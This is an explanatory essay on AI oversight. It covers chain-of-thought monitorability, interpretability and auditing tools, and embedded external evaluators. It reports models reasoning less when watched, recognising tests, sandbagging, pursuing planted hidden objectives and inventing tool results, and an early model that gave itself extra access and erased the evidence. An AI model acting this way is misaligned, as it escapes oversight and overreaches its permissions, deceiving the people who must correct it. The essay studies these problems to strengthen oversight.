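In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers studied which parts of a model's development affect monitorability. They tracked two proxies: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and controllability, meaning how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain.

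The first proxy improved as the model's perplexity fell. Perplexity, measured here after the first, general stage of training, shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct fragment of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Some changes to a model's design also helped it solve problems without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

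This puts developers in an awkward position, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways they make models more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity and greater capability reliably go together, and wants every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 models, measured on its own code. The logarithm of that perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

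A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning it has to write down. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. With eight loops, the 100-layer model in the earlier example could do 800 of its 1,000 steps before it had to write.

AISI has tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. It rated the problems by how long a strong competition-level student would need. According to 凤凰网's report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model that AISI had tested before got beyond about 6. Both figures are estimates. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on a wider range of tasks, in which Astra's success rate would fall to half at a task length of probably 15 to 40 minutes.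 This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to forecast how oversight of AI might weaken. By December, AISI's researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and earlier work by OpenAI also suggest that models, once poor at controlling what their reasoning reveals, have become somewhat better at it, at least when told to.

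The 40-minute figure describes what Astra can do when it is not allowed to write out its steps. When it is allowed to, it might still write them out, and a monitor could read them. But there are now fewer problems on which it has to. If a model's reasoning on a 20-minute problem showed no sign of a certain consideration, an inspector used to be able to argue that the model could not have solved the problem without writing down the important steps, but that argument no longer works for Astra.

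### Chains of thought and minutes

A chain of thought is in some ways like the minutes of a meeting. Writing helps both committees and models think, but what they write can change when they know someone will read it. FOMC members asked fewer questions once they expected their discussions to be published, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Minutes can also omit a private conversation that settled the matter, and a chain of thought can similarly omit a hint that the model used to reach its answer.

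A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can draw on it when answering. The text is therefore more like the papers a committee has in front of it during a meeting than the minutes, which describe a discussion that is already over and cannot affect the decision. An inspector who can run the model can test whether it used the reasoning by deleting it, cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changes.

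In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by removing the reasoning or inserting mistakes into it. On a set of algebra problems, the model gave a different answer more than 60 per cent of the time when it had no chain of thought. On three sets of mostly simple science questions, the answer changed less than 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that the reasoning there had little effect on the answer. An unchanged answer is not conclusive, because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake, or had two sufficient reasons and lost only one.

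If altering the text changes the answer, this shows that the model used the text, but not that the text is complete. In the Rooney example, the run of (A) answers may have led the model to write a bad argument about football, which then led it to the wrong answer. In that case, altering the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test even though it never mentions the run of (A) answers.

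The inspector can separate these influences by swapping the texts. She takes the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and inserts it after the question without the hint, then does the reverse. If the answer follows the reasoning in both cases, the hint affected the answer by changing what the model wrote. If the answer follows the hint whichever reasoning she inserts, the hint affected it by some route other than the text, and she would have to look for that influence in the model's activations.

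## Reading the internal activity of an AI system

A hint that affects a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning must still act through the model's activations, because the model computes every answer from them. Whoever runs the model can record the activations, but a complete recording is only a very long list of numbers.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer represents each fragment of text as a list of 10,000 numbers. Reading a loan application of 1,000 fragments then produces a billion numbers (100 × 10,000 × 1,000), and none of them has a label such as "missed payment". To explain the decision, an inspector has to find patterns in these numbers that correspond to something she understands, and then show that they affected the answer. This approach assumes that such patterns exist, but they may not. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*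 (2025) is one of the few works to state the assumption openly. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the general methods that neural networks learn.

### Probes

A probe is a small program that looks for one chosen piece of information in the activations. To build one, a researcher needs cases where she already knows the answer, such as 1,000 loan applications from women and 1,000 from men. She records the model's activations on each and fits a weight to every number:

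score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are the activations and the w's are the probe's own weights, chosen so that women's applications tend to score above zero and men's below. If the probe also works on new applications, even though the form never asks for the applicant's sex, the model has probably derived something closely related to sex from other details.

Probes take little enough computation to run on every answer. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested them on models that he and other researchers had trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. The probes detected the misbehaviour almost perfectly, but MacDiarmid and his colleagues cautioned that behaviour planted this way might be unusually easy to detect.

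A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. It can show that information is present in the model's internal activity, but not that the model used it. For example, a loan model could register an applicant's sex without using it in its decision. The probe could also be detecting whether applicants are nurses rather than their sex, if most of the nurses in the sample were women.

Some probes come closer to identifying why a model gave its answer. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) found that a probe could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. But researchers can train such a probe only with examples where they already know what caused the answer.

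### Sparse autoencoders

Other tools look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. This is usually difficult because a single number in an activation rarely has only one meaning. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the activation. Each concept is then a pattern across many numbers, called a direction, and the directions overlap.

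Suppose an activation has only two numbers but the model needs three concepts:

- income: (1, 0)
- debt: (−0.5, 0.87)
- address: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation (2, 0) could be two parts income. It could also be three parts income, one part debt and one part address, because the last two together cancel one part of income. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of them. Its training minimises

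squared error of the rewritten activation + λ × sum of the amounts used,

where λ sets how strongly it favours short descriptions. The amounts add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the first wins. For each activation, the researcher gets a short list of active directions, known as features. She or another AI model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

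Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training of sparse autoencoders rewards accurate reconstruction from a few features, whether or not anyone can understand them. The label given to a feature may also describe something that merely accompanies it in the texts examined so far. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In their tests, ordinary probes had been better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests.

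Some researchers now doubt that the numbers needed untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons (its individual computing units) seemed to have a clear meaning. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, inspectors can study the network itself instead of a substitute for it, but they would still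 have to work out how a very large number of readable neurons together led to one loan refusal.

### Changing an activation

A researcher can test whether a model uses an internal pattern by changing that pattern and checking how the answer changes. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The active features suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the answer, replacing it would not have produced the capital of California.

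This applies the "without it" test for an operative reason inside the model. A researcher could similarly weaken the direction associated with women while a model reads a loan application. If the model then approved an application it had refused, this would be evidence that it had inferred the applicant's sex and used it. A tester who can only edit the form could not change the applicant's sex directly, because the form has no box for it.

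The result could still mislead her. Weakening that direction might also weaken the one for nursing, or create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Detailed maps like the one for Dallas take a lot of work for each prompt, and their features come from a substitute network that imitates the original. Šekrst and Geld still treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, because the researchers read its result from the original model's answer.

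Simpler interventions can be useful too. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often seemed to recognise when its safety was being tested, so it might not have behaved as well in real use. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

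### Translating activations into text

The newest tools produce descriptions in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy learns to turn an activation into a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original, as measured by

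share recovered = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation / squared error of always guessing the average activation).

This share was about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. The descriptions also contained useful information, such as a user's sex or occupation when the conversation implied it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

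Descriptions of a model's activations can also provide evidence about its motives. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, whereas someone who saw only its actions might have thought it was tidying up.

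The descriptions also contain invented details, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims about the input does not fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that during training the descriptions become better guides to a model's behaviour but also gain unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training method that curbs this increase in unsupported details.

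The cause is what the training rewards. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that reconstruction does not penalise a false addition if the rebuilt activation is the same. Šekrst and Geld imagine a pattern described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflecting a decision to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, so replacing the second half of the description with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class might hardly change the reconstruction score.

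Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and checking them by other methods. In one check, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model's choices changed accordingly, which is good evidence that this pattern affects them. But adding it might work like putting a new instruction in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the original description captured a belief the model already had.

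Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on tasks that resemble an audit, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, the model had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some of the descriptions revealed this with phrases like "mock license records", and only about 1 per cent of descriptions of honest work raised a false alarm.

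In another task, the model saw 30 questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers selected cases in which it got the last question wrong and tested whether the descriptions showed if the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Yet Denamganaï found with a probe that similar information was present in activations, while monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of it, so in that experiment the information was lost when activations were translated into descriptions.

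A simpler translator called the Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards sources of noise and more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model used. The reader must still guess how the listed words are connected.

### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known trial of these tools for auditing took place in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

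The objective concerned reward models, programs that grade another model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in these programs. One was that they give higher grades to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and finally to conceal this when asked. The model also began to exploit biases it had seen only in the documents. It had therefore acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned would earn high grades from reward models.

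Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Among them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The data helped greatly because it contained the documents about the biases, so auditors who noticed strange answers could search for text that might explain them. According to Šekrst and Geld, auditors using earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders had not found the objective without the training data.

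The fourth team could look for odd behaviour only by sending the model prompts and reading its answers. It had no documents to search or activations to examine, and it did not find the objective.

This result fits the argument that black-box access is not enough for some audits, but four teams are a small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth. That team lacked both weights and data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The other three teams' successes don't prove that their access is reliable either. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes out of three rule out only a success rate below about 37 per cent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and all three concern the same model.

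Auditors did worse in a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Several techniques, including probes and sparse autoencoders, looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming, information that an auditor of a real model would not have.

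### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can't search for the same objective twice, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the audits. In July 2025 its researchers reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that one agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Another agent investigated Marks and colleagues' model. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* puts that agent's success rate at 10 to 13 per cent with realistic access, rising to 42 per cent when the researchers pooled findings from several investigations. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents did better on an intentionally misaligned model when given the team's descriptions of its activations, and could then succeed without its training data.

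In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models trained not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

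| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many attempts to start the model's answer for it | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The second of these black-box tools, which makes the model write the user's messages, comes from Marks and colleagues. A model trained to keep a secret in its answers may reveal it when writing as the user. One model in the benchmark gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write users' messages, it wrote as people who claimed to work for Anthropic. With this tool the investigator discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on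 how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it. None of the white-box tools helped. An ordinary chat window does not let a user make the model write the user's messages, so black-box access can also vary in quality.

White-box tools helped with some models. The investigator noticed that one model opposed the regulation of AI in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. In another case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, which were a clue to the model's planted habit of cheating on software tests, but the investigator did not know how to use this evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles.

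Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future dishonest model would resemble.

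### Behaviour that nobody planted

Each of these models has a planted fault. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead examines strange behaviour collected from ordinary use. In one case, Google's model Gemma explained a short program and gave the wrong range for the results of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

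The researchers assembled many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. This predictor could read the conversation and, in some trials, also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another model had searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

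The tools probably succeeded earlier because they pick out concepts that are out of place. A planted behaviour often produces such a concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually visible in the prompt. The tools generally detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected them. Where a change to the prompt did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

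Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly compared people's explanations with an outsider's guess.

This is less of a problem for many audits, because an inspector who can change a loan application and run the model again doesn't need to predict the result. A full investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars. She needs the internal tools when she can't isolate a factor by changing the input, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. She is also least able to check the tools' findings in these cases.

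### Asking the model

Auditing would be simpler if models could report their own internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested whether they can, in experiments described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

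Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had injected nothing. In the successful cases it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. Some of the details it gave, such as the thought seeming "overly intense", may have been embellishment.

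Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason, like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. The model's replies seem to have depended to some extent on its earlier activations, so altering those activations could make the replies wrong.

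*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same basic test as earlier work. The researchers tell the model that half the trials contain an injected thought, and they score detecting a thought separately from naming it. These details matter because a model that always answers yes would be right half the time.

A model that notices a foreign pattern in its internal activity may still not know why it refused a loan. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing that kind of self-knowledge by training models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, and predicted about as well as a stronger model that had only read the conversation. To see whether self-knowledge had helped, the researchers trained two small models on data about themselves and on the same kind of data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour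 as well as the other model predicted its own. Earlier experiments with hints had given mixed results, and larger models may differ, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer a model's account of itself to a well-informed outsider's.

### Two explanations of one network

Even with perfect tools, an inspector might find more than one explanation that fits. Suppose a tiny network flags a loan form if exactly one of two applicants has signed it. It has two internal units:

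- unit 1 = the number of signatures (0, 1 or 2)
- unit 2 = 1 if both have signed, otherwise 0.

The network calculates unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 and flags the form if the result is above zero. One explanation is that it counts the signatures and subtracts two if both are there. Another is that unit 1 records whether anyone has signed, unit 2 records whether both have, and the network flags forms where the first is true and the second is false.

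An inspector could test the two explanations by setting the units to all six combinations of these values, but both correctly predict the flag each time, so the flag alone cannot show her which is right. If she can also see the number behind the flag, she has more evidence. With unit 2 at 0, changing unit 1 from 1 to 2 changes that number from 1 to 2, which favours counting.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of how each one computes a logical function. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network. A large language model leaves room for far more competing explanations, and nobody can list them all.

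When two explanations fit a network's activity, how much the difference between them matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. If both make the same prediction about every possible change to an application, they agree on the reasons that determine the decision, and a rejected applicant need not care whether the network counts or uses logic. But an inspector may have tried only a few changes, and the explanations may disagree about one she did not try, such as changing the applicant's sex.

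### Anthropic's change of priorities

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to these difficulties. During 2025 the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering and turned to practical safety problems on which it could measure its progress.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long worked towards a complete account of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. The need for such tools had also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without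 writing out its reasoning, and Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools on models in use, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a monitor indicated that a model had tried to hide something, an outside auditor would want to change the relevant activations and see whether the model still tried to hide it. The auditor could do this only if Anthropic let them work with the model's internals.

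## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor who wants to alter a model's activations, or ask its developers why they released it, has to work inside the company. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to non-public systems, data or staff. An embedded evaluator may be able to read the records of a training run and question the engineer who ran it. How much evaluators can see and publish depends on what the company has agreed to.

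### Why test more than the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so it is an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about all of them. A model might pass every test of its behaviour and still be dangerous because the company gives it too many permissions and nobody reads the alerts. Auditors would therefore also look at how staff use AI internally, how the company protects its information, and how it makes decisions about safety.

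The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, because the agents responsible were running in OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that such a test could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

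A whole company is harder to audit than a set of accounts, partly because nobody has agreed on the criteria for passing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was giving her own views, says that auditing before those criteria exist is the wrong order. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

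Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the company state its safety claims and that evaluators try to prove or disprove each one. This gives the evaluators something definite to examine, but it doesn't provide the measurements they lack. For instance, a company could claim that its training never rewarded a model for undermining its developers. That claim is clear enough, but competent evaluators might disagree about what evidence would establish it.

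### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can report mainly on one system. She might conclude that a model refused nearly all dangerous requests in her tests, assuming the company gave her the model it actually uses. They considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general.

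At AAL-2 she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. She might be able to report whether staff follow the company's safety policy when they use its models internally. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 she relies even less on the company's statements and examines a wider range of systems and processes. She could rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4.

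The lower levels can't rule this out because an auditor can check the records she receives much more easily than she can check whether any are missing. Suppose a company has two powerful internal models and shows her only one. Even if the weights, logs and interviews are all genuine and her findings about that model are correct, her conclusion about the company will be wrong. Studying the same records for longer won't reveal the second model.

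To find it, she needs evidence that the company does not control. If she could measure for herself that the company's chips had done 100 units of computation in a quarter, and its logs accounted for only 80, she would know to ask about the other 20. She would probably miss a gap of 0.1 units, which is one reason to speak of ruling out material deception rather than all deception. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want companies to help pilot the methods.

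Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It recommends that they start with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intend.

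### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments for about a year before it sent a team into the company. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public version would leave out. METR also asked for more evidence, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

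An auditor can accept a company's conclusion but reject its reasons, as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of the questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to the review, only 16 people were surveyed, so a single answer is about 6 per cent of the total.

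METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR's agreement might satisfy a reader who wanted to know only whether the model was dangerous, but its review also showed readers interested in how well Anthropic reaches such conclusions that the company's published argument had been inadequate.

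METR has also tried assessing several companies together. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only with the companies' approval.

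Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied between reviews. The table compares three from the autumn of 2026. The first is METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) published in September. The second is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The third is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came from its embedded work.

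| Published | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus ten working days with the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part; made no redactions |
| 5 November | Eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |

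A company's veto over publication might do harm even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and altered none of their conclusions. But an evaluator who knows that the company can block publication might choose milder words in the first draft, as members of the FOMC seem to have done once they expected publication. Comparing the draft with the published text would not reveal such a change.

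### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's embedded team wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build a better one sooner, outsiders have less time to notice a danger and respond.

The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also saw employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The data included measurements from different stages of training and forecasts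 of how a future model would perform.

Anthropic described this as "employee-like access" but could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore based its assessment on Anthropic's records and on what staff said about them. The questions METR asked were closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the assessment could not have shown that the records were complete.

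Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. The team said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but this reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

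When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An outsider with only the public models would also have missed part of the trend. METR learned when one unreleased model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place that model on the same timeline as the company's public models.

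METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace has doubled, the increase equals one whole unit of the old pace, and the other 20 per cent of that increase would have come from something else. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly

1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2

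times the old pace. METR called the 80 per cent figure subjective and substantially uncertain.

The interviews show why this was hard to estimate. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause. In informal Slack polls, staff answering with emoji reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would not have settled the question, because a researcher who can prepare an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

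Anthropic's employees are probably reliable about how their work has changed, but less so about what caused the company's models to improve, since none of them has seen how the same year would have gone without AI. Their disagreement was useful because it gave METR a reason not to adopt whichever explanation sounded most sensible.

### The missing evidence

METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but it said Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

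Readers can therefore see the benchmark estimates, but not most of the evidence that led the team to settle on a factor of about two. This may matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of various bottlenecks, which a reader would most want to check before accepting that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

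Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but, according to Brinsa, defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to speed up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a more general reason for letting evaluators see what the company won't publish: some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

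This argument is serious, because an account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help a less careful company do the same, which would defeat the safety purpose of publishing it. But a company that cared only about profit would want to hide the same details, so the redactions can't show which motive Anthropic acted on. Redacting a finding that embarrassed Anthropic but was useless to its rivals would be more revealing. The public can't look for such a case, but METR could, because it saw the passages before Anthropic removed them.

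More people could check the evidence without it being published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give their full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. A second evaluator could also read the hidden evidence under the same promise of secrecy and write down an estimate before seeing METR's conclusion. If the two estimates were far apart, readers would know that the result depended heavily on who made the judgement.

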